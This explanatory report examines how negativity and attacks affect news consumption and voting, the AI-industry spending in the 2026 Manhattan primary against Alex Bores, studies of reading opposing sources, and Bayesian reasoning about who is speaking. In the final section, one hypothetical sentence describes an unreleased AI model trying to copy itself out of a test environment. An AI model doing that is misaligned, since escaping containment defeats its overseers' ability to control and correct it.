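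Each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of an average-length headline by 2.3%. This is a small effect. The average headline got about 139 clicks for every 10,000 times it appeared, so one more negative word would add roughly three clicks.

The finding held up when Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had AI models judge the tone of each headline instead of counting words. Their check didn't support a second finding, that positive headlines put readers off. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health notes that sadness, not anger, seemed to drive the clicks. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of personal attacks, which are more likely to make people angry than sad.

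*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant because it examined who the negativity was about. Across 43,932 headlines from the same Upworthy archive, negativity about groups that readers didn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, while negativity about their own groups raised them by only 1.6%. At Upworthy's average click rate, a 14.1% increase is about 20 more clicks per 10,000 views. If this carried over to AI, the headline "Doomers push bill to require safety tests" would attract mainly people who don't consider themselves doomers.

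The effect of negative language may not carry over even to other websites. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, reports more than 150,000 randomized headline tests on 398 news platforms. Negative language had no effect on average, but it helped on some platforms and hurt on others. Five experiments with 8,369 people suggest that the effect depends on what readers want. Those who wanted credible information suspected that a negative headline was trying to manipulate them and were less interested in it, while those who wanted to enjoy themselves sometimes found it more appealing. *Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025), which followed the choices of about 25,000 users of a news app, reports that individual taste matters as well.

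Using an attack to get people to read about AI policy may attract those who want to watch a fight and put off those who want to know whether a testing law would work. A higher click count would not show this change in audience.

Extra attention doesn't necessarily mean more trust in the publisher either. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) followed the registered users of a major European newspaper for 40 weeks. They estimated the effect of polarizing articles using shifts in the newspaper's topics and an election that affected only some of its readers. When the newspaper published more polarizing articles, readers spent more time on its site but were no more likely to subscribe.

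Around the election, polarizing articles made readers less likely to subscribe and more likely to cancel. For articles with hostile us-versus-them language, Yan and Miller estimate that one extra click lowered the chance of subscribing that week by 1.6 percentage points. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, because only 0.63% of readers subscribed in a typical week, so the average reader's chance could not have fallen by that much. A fall that large could apply only to readers who were already unusually likely to subscribe.

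### Rude debates on television

People also pay more attention to a rude argument than to a polite one with the same content. For *The New Videomalaise*, Mutz and Reeves (2005) hired two actors to play congressional candidates on a talk show and filmed each debate twice, with the same positions and reasons both times. In the polite version, the candidates listened patiently and said things like "I'm really glad Bob raised the issue". In the rude version, they interrupted, rolled their eyes and told each other they were missing the point.

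Mutz and Reeves ran three experiments. In the first, 67 people watched 20 minutes of either the polite or the rude version of the debate, and those who saw the rude one trusted politicians, Congress and the system of government less afterwards. The second, with 155 people, added a group that watched a video about basketball free throws. The rude debate lowered trust compared with the basketball video, while the polite debate made no significant difference. In the third, electrodes on the hands of 16 viewers showed that rudeness made them more physically aroused.

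Viewers in the second experiment found the rude version of the debate more entertaining and were more eager to watch the program again. They rated the two versions equally informative, but those ratings don't measure how much they remembered.

When interviewers called about a month later, the groups no longer differed in trust. In the first experiment, the rude debate lowered trust most among people who avoid conflict in their own lives, while people who enjoy arguments trusted politicians slightly more after watching it. A shouting match about AI could therefore drive away some of the audience and entertain others.

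The rudeness was also mild. Telling opponents that they have missed the point is still a comment on their argument, whereas calling them corrupt shifts attention from the argument to their character. A personal attack could therefore distract viewers more than the rudeness in these debates did.

### What negative campaigns achieve

The largest body of research on whether attacks work is about election campaigns. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) is a meta-analysis of 111 studies. The table shows its estimates, in standard deviations, of how negative campaigning compares with positive, neutral or less negative campaigning.

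| Outcome | Number of findings | Effect of going negative |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the ad or campaign | 21 | +0.35 |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | +0.07 |
| Interest in the campaign | 10 | 0.00 |
| Liking for the target | 31 | −0.14 |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.02 |
| Votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.04 |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 |

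The effects on interest and on both measures of voting are too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on memory is the largest. A typical person who saw a negative ad would remember it better than about 64% of those who saw a positive one. But people who saw negative ads learned only slightly more about the campaign.

Attacks made people like both the target and the attacker less. The attacker's loss seems larger, although the two estimates come from different sets of studies. Only ten studies compared the two directly, and their results were inconclusive. *What the research shows*, a later review by the Polarization Research Lab, also concludes that attackers lose more goodwill than their targets, and that any effect on votes is generally short-lived.

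Lau and colleagues compared negative campaigns with other kinds of campaign rather than with no campaign at all, so their results don't show that attack ads do nothing. If attacking an opponent and praising one's own candidate each won 2% more votes, the table would show no difference between them. The researchers' definition of "negative" also covers criticism of a candidate's record and policies, so the table can't isolate the effect of attacks on character.

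Almost all of this research is about candidates attacking each other. In AI politics the attacker is often a super PAC, which can't lose votes if people come to dislike it. That should make attacking safer, unless news coverage focuses on the super PAC itself.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

This happened in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

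Nguyen (2026) reports in *AI tried to bury this politician* that Bores entered the race in October 2025 against better-known candidates, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy. The attack ads began in December. One criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that had contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and suggested that his call to abolish the agency was hypocritical. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and that a Palantir billionaire was helping to pay for the ad.

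Other ads and mailers described Bores as an opponent of AI and named him as the author of the RAISE Act. This may have helped him in one of the most Democratic districts in the country. Voters who wanted to regulate AI learned that he did too, and that some of Trump's donors were trying to stop him. Alyssa Cass, a spokeswoman for Bores, told Nguyen that the campaign had expected to work hard to interest voters in AI, but its opponents "started doing that work for us".

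In February a group affiliated with Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps fund, began supporting Bores. The New Yorker, The New York Times and Politico then covered the race as part of the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bores didn't buy an ad of his own until May 11. By then an Emerson College poll showed him two points behind Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* reports that Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, and that Schlossberg came third with 11%. Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information.

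### How much the AI groups spent

Reports of the spending differ by millions of dollars, mainly because they use different dates and count different groups. The money against Bores is easier to trace, because nearly all of the reported sum went through one super PAC, Think Big, which belongs to Leading the Future:

- By early March, the network had spent $1.95 million against him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.
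- An early version of the race's page in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* put Think Big's spending at $4.17 million.
- By June 8 it had reached $6.47 million, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).
- In mid-June it was $7.6 million, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*.
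- The last figure, from The Verge (2026), was $8.15 million.

The candidate gives a larger figure in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026). This seems to be the amount he said donors had pledged to stop him, which is more than they had spent.

Estimates of the money spent in his favor depend on whose spending they include. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts only the Public First network and gives $13 million. City & State ($18 million) and The Verge ($19.4 million) include a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic. Adding $19.4 million to $8.15 million gives $27.55 million, which Rogelberg (2026) rounds down in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* and The Information rounds up to "nearly $30 million".

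These totals exclude the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent on Lasher. Including it brings the sum to about $37.5 million. AI groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, so he was hardly an underdog by June, though he may have been one in December.

### More attention, but how many votes?

Bores did get national attention. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist in New York, told Nguyen that he had been "a virtual unknown" outside political circles, and few House candidates get so much coverage. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) goes further, reporting that his popularity surged after the attacks began. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved,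 and that the backlash took him "to within a few thousand votes" of a seat.

Bores's rise from single digits to 35% doesn't show that the attacks won him votes. Over the same months, supporters spent millions of dollars on advertising for him, and voters were starting to pay attention to the race. We can't tell from the result whether, if the AI industry had ignored him, he would have finished with, say, 15%, or won the seat with 40% on his own record.

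The effect of the attacks alone would have been easiest to see before the supporting money arrived. The polls from early March are close to that, since the attackers had spent $1.95 million by then and Public First's side only about $600,000. Transformer reports that a poll commissioned by Public First put Bores first with 20%, while one commissioned by Leading the Future had him at 11%, well behind Schlossberg. A third poll, for another candidate, also had him at 11%. With results this far apart, the polls don't show whether Bores was leading or far behind after three months of attacks.

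The Bores campaign told Nguyen that its own polls showed more support for Bores among people whom the attacks had reached. This is weak evidence even if the polling was sound, because people who follow politics closely are more likely to notice an attack ad and may have preferred Bores anyway. Leading the Future could have measured the effect by sending its mailers to a random half of households and polling both halves.

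The money supporting Bores was arguably a result of the attacks. Brown and colleagues report that Larsen said his decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats", and Public First's super PAC exists to oppose Leading the Future. If the attacks brought in $19.4 million for Bores, they may well have helped him overall. But that would show how rich donors react to an attack, and voters might react quite differently.

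Lasher also supported AI regulation, so the vote was not a choice for or against it. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centers, according to Axios. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said before the vote that Lasher was very good on AI too and that "We win either way." A Manhattan Democrat who cared only about AI safety could have voted for either candidate, and few voters had that as their only concern. In a national survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. Lasher also had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who held the seat.

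Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to warn other politicians that the industry will go after those who regulate it without its input. The threat didn't look very effective, since Lasher, the winner, also promised to regulate AI. But some state legislators may have mainly noticed that the law's sponsor lost.

### The law or the money?

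News coverage of the race was mostly about money. All seven news articles (Brown and colleagues, Nguyen, Rogelberg, Axios, City & State, NOTUS and Transformer) discuss the AI industry's spending. Only two explain anything that the RAISE Act does, and Rogelberg doesn't mention it by name. Nguyen mentions in passing that the law restricts the release of the most advanced models. Brown and colleagues explain that it requires large AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. The Leading the Future network was punishing Bores for the law even though, they report, it had accepted the amended version.

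Seven articles are a small sample, and stories about an election naturally cover who paid for it. But the candidates talked about the money too. Schlossberg told Bores in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Leading the Future called Bores "bought and sold by Anthropic", and Bores made the billionaires opposing him a theme of his campaign. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either company.

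Much of this was misleading even about the money. Leading the Future's best-known donors included OpenAI's president but not OpenAI itself. Carson said his side had raised $30 million from nonprofit groups before Anthropic gave it $20 million. "OpenAI against Anthropic" was a simpler story, but readers could follow it without learning whether requiring safety reports from AI companies is a good idea.

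## Do people avoid sources from the other side, and what happens when they read them?

Most people prefer to read sources from their own side, but few avoid the other side completely, and many read little about politics from anyone. When researchers got people to see more of the other side for weeks, the participants' views mostly moved slightly towards it or didn't change. The exception is a well-known Twitter experiment in which Republicans became more conservative. None of these studies tested arguments about AI policy.

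### Giving up money to avoid the other side

Selective exposure is the observed tendency to choose sources that agree with one's own views. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, tested whether people would give up a chance at more money to avoid opposing views. In September 2015, shortly after the Supreme Court struck down state bans on same-sex marriage, they asked 202 Americans to read eight statements against their own position on the issue for a chance to win $10. Participants could instead read eight statements from their own side for a chance to win $7.

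Sixty-three percent of them chose the smaller prize (64% of those who supported same-sex marriage and 61% of those who opposed it). In a repeat with 245 people, 62% overall chose it.

People who avoided the other side gave up very little money, so their choice doesn't necessarily show a strong aversion. The $3 was a difference in a prize that most people would not win, and Frimer and colleagues didn't tell them the odds. If one person in 202 won, choosing the smaller prize cost each person about 1.5 cents on average. Frimer and colleagues also point out that they had no comparison group of people choosing between texts that neither supported nor opposed their views. More than a third of the participants chose to read the other side.

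In later studies, Frimer and colleagues asked people how interested they were in hearing from different groups of voters, on a scale from −100 to 100. In 2015, Barack Obama's voters rated hearing from supporters of Marco Rubio, a Republican, at −25, and Mitt Romney's voters rated hearing from supporters of Bernie Sanders at −42. People found hearing from the other side about as appealing as taking out the trash, and more appealing than having a tooth pulled. But they weren't eager to hear from their own side either. Obama voters rated hearing from Sanders supporters at only −6, and Romney voters rated hearing from Rubio supporters at only +6.

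A gap between the two ratings could arise because people seek agreement or because they avoid disagreement. A Canadian sample helps separate these explanations because it included undecided voters as a comparison. Supporters of the left-wing New Democrats and of the Conservatives were both more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side, but only the New Democrats were less interested than undecided voters in hearing from the other side. The sample included only 28 Conservatives, so Frimer and colleagues could easily have missed some avoidance among them.

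Across all their studies, which included 2,417 people, liberals and conservatives preferred their own side about equally. When asked why, people on both sides said they expected that listening to an opponent would be frustrating and tiring, and would harm their relationship with that person. Reading an article can also be frustrating and tiring, but it doesn't put a relationship at risk, so people may avoid opponents more than they avoid opposing texts. On social media, it is hard to separate avoiding a person from avoiding what they write. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment in which bot accounts followed Twitter users. Each bot appeared to support the user's party, the other party or neither.

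### Choosing between headlines

Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, made the choice more like a news feed. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of made-up Facebook posts, each with a news headline. This was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at once so that researchers can work out how much each one affects people's choices. The posts varied in these ways:

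- The source was Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News".
- The post named a human author, said that AI had generated the article, or gave no author.
- The headline favored Republicans, favored Democrats or was neutral.
- The subject was abortion, immigration, veterans or infrastructure.
- The post had many, some or few likes, comments and shares.

Half of the participants picked the article in each pair that they would rather read in more detail, and the other half picked the one they found more trustworthy. If a feature made no difference, participants would pick articles with it 50% of the time.

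| Source | Chosen to read | Chosen as more trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the participant's own side | 58% | 64% |
| Outlet on the other side | 42% | 40% |
| "AI News" | 45% | 41% |

People have a clear but moderate preference for reading their own side. This preference is smaller than the gap in trust, so some people were evidently willing to read an outlet they trusted less. The results were similar for divisive subjects, such as abortion, and less divisive ones, such as infrastructure.

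People showed no statistically significant preference for "AI News" over the other side's outlet, although Zoizner and colleagues had expected one because people would see a machine as neutral. People were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose an article by a human than one by AI. When a post from their own side said that AI had generated the article, they no longer preferred to read it, although they still trusted it more.

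These findings are about AI as an author, so they don't show whether a Republican would open an MSNBC article about testing AI models. Participants also never had to read the articles they picked, so choosing an opposing one had no consequences for them.

### Mostly moderate news diets

Records of what people read online show less division. *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021), by the Princeton political scientist Andrew Guess, used Americans' browsing data from 2015 and 2016 to score each person's news diet from left to right. Most people, whatever their politics, had fairly moderate diets, and about a quarter of what they read came from mainstream news sites and portals. The distributions of Democrats' and Republicans' scores overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016. A small group of partisans made a disproportionate share of the visits to slanted sites.

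PoliSciData's *New Study Reveals Even Higher News Bias in 2016 Election* describes another study of browsing during the 2016 campaign, which found that partisans were two to three times as isolated from each other in their election news as earlier research had suggested.

Television audiences are more divided than online ones. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) found that about 4% of Americans were in partisan echo chambers online, while 17% got their television news only from partisan sources on one side, according to Penn Engineering. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) estimate that about 15% of Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Relatively few viewers who share a channel's politics also watch channels from the other side.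 But Broockman and Kalla also argue that people can get into the habit of watching a partisan channel for nonpolitical reasons, so one-sided viewing doesn't prove that someone is avoiding the other side.

### Why choices and browsing records disagree

An experiment makes people choose between clearly labeled political options, but most people online can skip politics altogether. Nieman Lab's *Republicans and Democrats read a lot of the same news* (2020) notes in its account of Guess's research that most people don't read much about politics.

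Suppose someone opens 100 news pages in a month. Ninety are from a portal or a site in the political middle, eight are from outlets on their own side and two are from the other side. When this person reads partisan news, they pick their own side 80% of the time, which would count as strong selective exposure in an experiment. Their overall news diet would also count as moderate in a browsing study, because 90% of the pages lean neither way.

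Browsing studies can also miss division within a single outlet, because they have usually assigned every article its outlet's average slant. A Democrat who reads only the liberal columnists in The New York Times then looks the same as a Republican who reads only the conservative ones. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, trained a language model on expert ratings and used it to score about a million articles that some 100 American outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets.

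By this measure, the average gap between the articles that Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook was 89% as large as the gap between the average New York Times article and the average Fox News article. It was also 53% larger than it would be if every article had its outlet's average slant. Guess may therefore overstate how much the two groups' reading overlaps, at least for Facebook.

However, people's clicks explained little of that gap. Braghieri and colleagues found that 83% of it was already present in the articles that appeared in users' feeds. A feed depends on the user's friends, the pages they follow and Facebook's ranking. Very slanted articles were also four times as likely as moderate ones to circulate widely. A person can therefore see mostly articles from their own side without avoiding articles from the other.

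*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) counted everything in people's feeds, including posts by friends. In mid-2020 the median American user got 50.4% of their feed from sources that shared their politics and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources that leaned neither way. Only about a fifth of users got more than 75% from like-minded sources. These figures are a poor measure of avoidance because they include nonpolitical posts. For a liberal user, a liberal friend's photo of a birthday cake counted as like-minded content. Political posts were only about 7% of what the median user saw.

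### Four experiments that changed what people saw

Seeing more of the other side might inform people, soften their attitudes or annoy them. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow a bot that reposted messages from the other side. In an experiment published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy invited Facebook users to subscribe to liberal or conservative news outlets. Nyhan and colleagues had Facebook show people fewer posts from like-minded sources. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular viewers of Fox News to watch CNN.

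| Experiment | Participants | Change | Length | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | About 1,650 Democrats and Republicans | Some followed a bot reposting the other side's politicians, commentators and media | 1 month | Republicans became more conservative by about 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations; Democrats did not change significantly |
| Levy | 37,494 Facebook users | Some could subscribe to up to four outlets from the other side | 2 months | Hostility to the other party fell by a few hundredths of a standard deviation; political opinions did not measurably change |
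| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | Some saw about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | None of eight measures of political attitudes changed measurably |
| Broockman and Kalla | 763 Fox News viewers | Some earned $15 an hour to watch CNN | 4 weeks | Several beliefs changed by 6 or 7 percentage points; ratings of Trump fell by 3 points out of 100; votes did not change |

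### Less of one side is not more of the other

The null result from Facebook is the most precise of the four, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of reading opponents than it may seem. Nyhan and colleagues ran the experiment from September 24 to December 23, 2020, around the presidential election, and cut the share of like-minded content in people's feeds from 53.7% to 36.2%. Most of the freed space went to sources that leaned neither way, and the share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

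For the average participant, that was roughly 16 more posts a day from the other side. If 7% of those were political, the same share as for the median user, that meant about one more political post a day. Participants were also less likely than the comparison group to click on, like or comment on the opposing posts they saw, and more likely to respond to the like-minded posts they saw.

The researchers measured affective polarization, meaning dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement on policy. They also measured how extreme people's views were, how they rated the candidates and whether they believed false claims about the election. They could rule out changes of more than 0.12 standard deviations in any of these measures. They found no significant effect in any subgroup either, when they divided people by ideology, political knowledge or how one-sided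 their feeds had been.

Facebook's owner, Meta, had an interest in this finding, and some of its employees were on the research team. But the academics took no money from Meta, published their plan in advance and had the final say on the analysis. Meta had also agreed that it could not block the results.

The experiment is good evidence that reducing the share of like-minded posts in people's feeds for three months does little to reduce polarization. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues didn't test whether increasing that share would make people more extreme. The experiment also couldn't undo the effects of people's earlier years on Facebook.

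### What Fox News viewers learned from CNN

Broockman and Kalla made a much larger change. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and little CNN. CJR (2022) reports that the participants said they watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week and that 92% were Republicans. The 304 people in the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week from August 31 to September 25, 2020. They had to pass short quizzes on the programs to get the money, and they got an average of 12.4 of the 15 questions right, according to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

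Given years of attacks by Trump on CNN, these viewers might have been expected to reject whatever it told them. Instead, they learned from it. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that, compared with the 459 who were not paid to switch, they were:

- 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States
- 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding
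- 7 points more likely to support voting by mail

*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that viewers who switched largely kept their attitudes on climate change, race and policing. They trusted Trump less but did not trust Biden more. They also became more likely to doubt that Fox News would report it if Trump did something bad. They didn't think any better of CNN, so people can learn from a source without coming to like it.

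Broockman and Kalla attribute the learning to "partisan coverage filtering", in which each network leaves out news that hurts its own side. Fox News barely mentioned that infection rates were much higher in the United States than elsewhere. CNN gave little coverage to the agreements Trump had brokered between Israel and two Arab states. Fox viewers who switched to CNN heard things they had not heard before and had no prepared reply to.

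The experiment also did not test the effect of getting news from both sides, because people who watched more CNN watched less Fox News. They replaced one network's selection of stories with the other's. They came to see the pandemic as more important and the racial protests that Fox News emphasized as less important. Some of that change may have come from watching less Fox News rather than more CNN. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group that gave up the same hours of Fox News to watch something without politics.

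Lempinen reports that two months later most participants had gone back to Fox News and to their former opinions, although Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive. The return to Fox News is evidence of selective exposure, because people still preferred the network after a month of learning that it hides its side's mistakes.

### Does reading opponents backfire?

The Twitter experiment is the only one of the four that supports the claim that hearing the other side makes people more extreme, and only for Republicans. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. People often cite the experiment as proof of the claim.

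The Fox News viewers were nearly all Republicans and moved the other way, so the result can't simply mean that Republicans react badly to opposing views. The difference may come from what each group saw. Bail's bot reposted 24 messages a day, many of them from politicians and commentators. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this with Levy's experiment, in which people saw posts from news outlets and became less hostile to the other party.

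A politician's post is more likely than a news report to attack the reader's side, and less likely to tell the reader something new. It is also short, often with room only for a conclusion or an insult. A month of the bot's messages comes to about 720 posts, or two hours of reading at ten seconds each. The CNN viewers watched about 23 hours of television, most of it detailed enough to teach them something.

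This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly, and the experiments also differed in platform and year. To test the explanation, researchers could randomly assign members of one party to read either posts by the other party's politicians or reports from news outlets that support the other party, then ask both groups the same questions.

The studies measured different things, and the choice of questions affects the results. Bail and colleagues asked about social policy, and Republicans' answers moved to the right. Levy found less hostility but no measurable change in political opinions. The CNN viewers changed their beliefs about current events more than their views on climate or race. "Polarization" is too broad a word for these reactions, because one person could learn that Biden did not plan to end police funding, dislike Democrats slightly less and still want the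 same policies as before.

The evidence against a backfire is good but not conclusive. Nyhan and colleagues could have missed a backfire as small as the low end of Bail's range, especially since they added so few opposing posts. In the experiment with ChatGPT, a warning that the chatbot favored the other party made people argue more, but they still moved towards its position. These results suggest that a backfire happens with some messages and some audiences but is not the usual response to an opposing argument.

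All of these findings come from people who were willing to take part. Broockman and Kalla included only Fox News viewers who had agreed they might watch CNN for pay, Bail's team had to pay people to follow the bot, and Levy's participants could decline the subscriptions. The people most determined to avoid the other side probably stayed out, and they might have reacted worse. But nobody can make these people read an opposing source outside an experiment either, so the results apply to most people who might try it.

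### Opposing sources on AI

For AI policy, it is harder to say which sources are on the other side. A Republican who worries about losing a job to AI may agree with Bernie Sanders about data centers and with Fox News about nearly every other issue. This reader would get a mixture of views on AI by choosing news by party, but could miss much more by following only one camp, such as accelerationists or safety advocates.

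If the CNN experiment is a guide, readers will learn most from the other side's sources when their usual ones have left out a fact. Someone who follows only people who share Sacks's view of Anthropic may never have heard that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. Someone who follows only supporters of Alex Bores may not know that the network attacking him had accepted the amended version of his law. A few news reports from the other side could fill either gap. A month of posts about "doomers" or greedy billionaires would be more like what the Republicans in Bail's experiment saw.

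## When is who is speaking evidence about what is said?

Who is speaking matters most when readers have to take the speaker's word for something, and less when they can check the reasons themselves. Suppose the chief scientist of an AI company announces that an unreleased model tried to copy itself out of a test environment. Outsiders can't examine the model, so they have to rely on the scientist's word, which philosophers call testimony. If the scientist instead argues that California's SB 53 spares startups, readers can look up the law's exemption for smaller companies and judge the argument themselves.

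Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, notes that people give arguments so that listeners don't have to rely on the speaker's word. But most essays on AI policy mix testimony with argument. A writer may explain the text of a bill in one paragraph and describe private conversations with engineers in the next. Evidence that the writer is dishonest is a good reason to doubt the account of the conversations, but readers who have the bill in front of them can judge the explanation without considering that evidence.

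### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. In its odds form, it is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that a certain person made a certain statement.

Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to the claim that a testing law would prevent serious accidents. A careful expert would affirm the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. An advocate who works for the law's supporters would affirm it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% if it were false.

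| Statement | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert affirms | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Advocate affirms | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Advocate denies | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |

The advocate's support is weak evidence, because the advocate would probably have given it anyway. The same percentages could apply to someone who sincerely believed in the law and would go on believing in it whatever the evidence showed. So even if Albergotti is right that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", readers still need to know whether they would have changed their minds if the danger weren't real.

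The advocate's denial is much more informative, because it goes against the advocate's interest. The political scientist Randall Calvert modeled this effect of biased advice. But such denials are rare, occurring only 7.5% of the time in this example, so a reader who consults the advocate will usually learn almost nothing.

A speaker's interest can also be hard to identify. If regulation would bankrupt AI companies, as Trump suggested, an executive who warns about AI is speaking against their own interest, and the warning deserves a lot of weight. It deserves very little if regulation would benefit the executive's company, as Sacks said of Anthropic.

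Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real and a 50% chance that warnings help the company. If warnings hurt the company, its chief executive would give one 40% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. If warnings help, those figures are 95% and 90%. After hearing a warning, the reader should raise the chance that the danger is real to 59% and the chance that warnings help the company to 80%. The second rises more because the executive is much more likely to give a warning if it helps the company.

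Nobody can measure these percentages for a real executive. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the question to ask about a statement is whether the person would have made it even if it were false.

### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

In the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Knowing only who is speaking, a listener might give the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, and their references check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

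The geologist's opinion was useful as a sign that good evidence existed, and the listener now has that evidence. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs only at night. Someone who learns that it is night has more reason to think the sidewalk is slippery, but someone who already knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the sidewalk from the time of day. In probability theory, the sprinkler "screens off" the night from the sidewalk. An argument screens off its author in the same way once a reader has fully checked it.

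Suppose there is a good argument for a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. An expert who has studied the argument accepts the claim 90% of the time if the argument is good and 10% of the time if it isn't. A reader who starts at even odds and learns only that the expert accepts the claim should move to 74%. A reader who checks the argument and finds it good should move to 80% and stay there after learning the expert's view, even if the expert rejects the claim.

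This example assumes that the expert knows nothing relevant beyond the argument, which is seldom true. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know about any evidence on the other side. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. Yudkowsky therefore thinks a statement about probability deserves slightly more belief when it comes from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent a career on the subject, than when it comes from Yudkowsky. But when Yudkowsky found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra was enough to settle who was right.

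A more common problem is that few readers can check every step of an argument. Suppose an argument has twelve steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A careful author gets each step right 95% of the time and a careless one 75%, and mistakes in different steps are independent. Before checking anything, the reader should give the careful author's argument a 54% chance of being sound and the careless author's 3%. If the reader confirms nine steps, these chances rise to 86% and 42%. The careful author's argument is then still twice as likely to be sound, down from 17 times as likely before the check.

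Some readers can't reliably tell a good step in an argument from a bad one. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) points out that if false arguments sound as convincing to them as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it's true.

This problem is sharper when the speaker is a paid advocate. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines box owners bidding to hire someone who will argue that the winner's box contains a diamond. The person hired writes down that conclusion first and then looks for reasons, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replies that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing argument is still some evidence.

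Both can be right, because an advocate's conclusion and argument are different pieces of evidence. Suppose a paid advocate always supports the law, but can find an argument that survives the reader's scrutiny 70% of the time if the law works and 35% of the time if it doesn't. The advocate's support alone is not evidence that the law works. But a reader who starts out 50% confident that it works should move to 67% after hearing a good argument from the advocate, and to 32% after hearing a poor one. The poor argument counts against the law because someone with a lot of money and a strong motive failed to find a better one.

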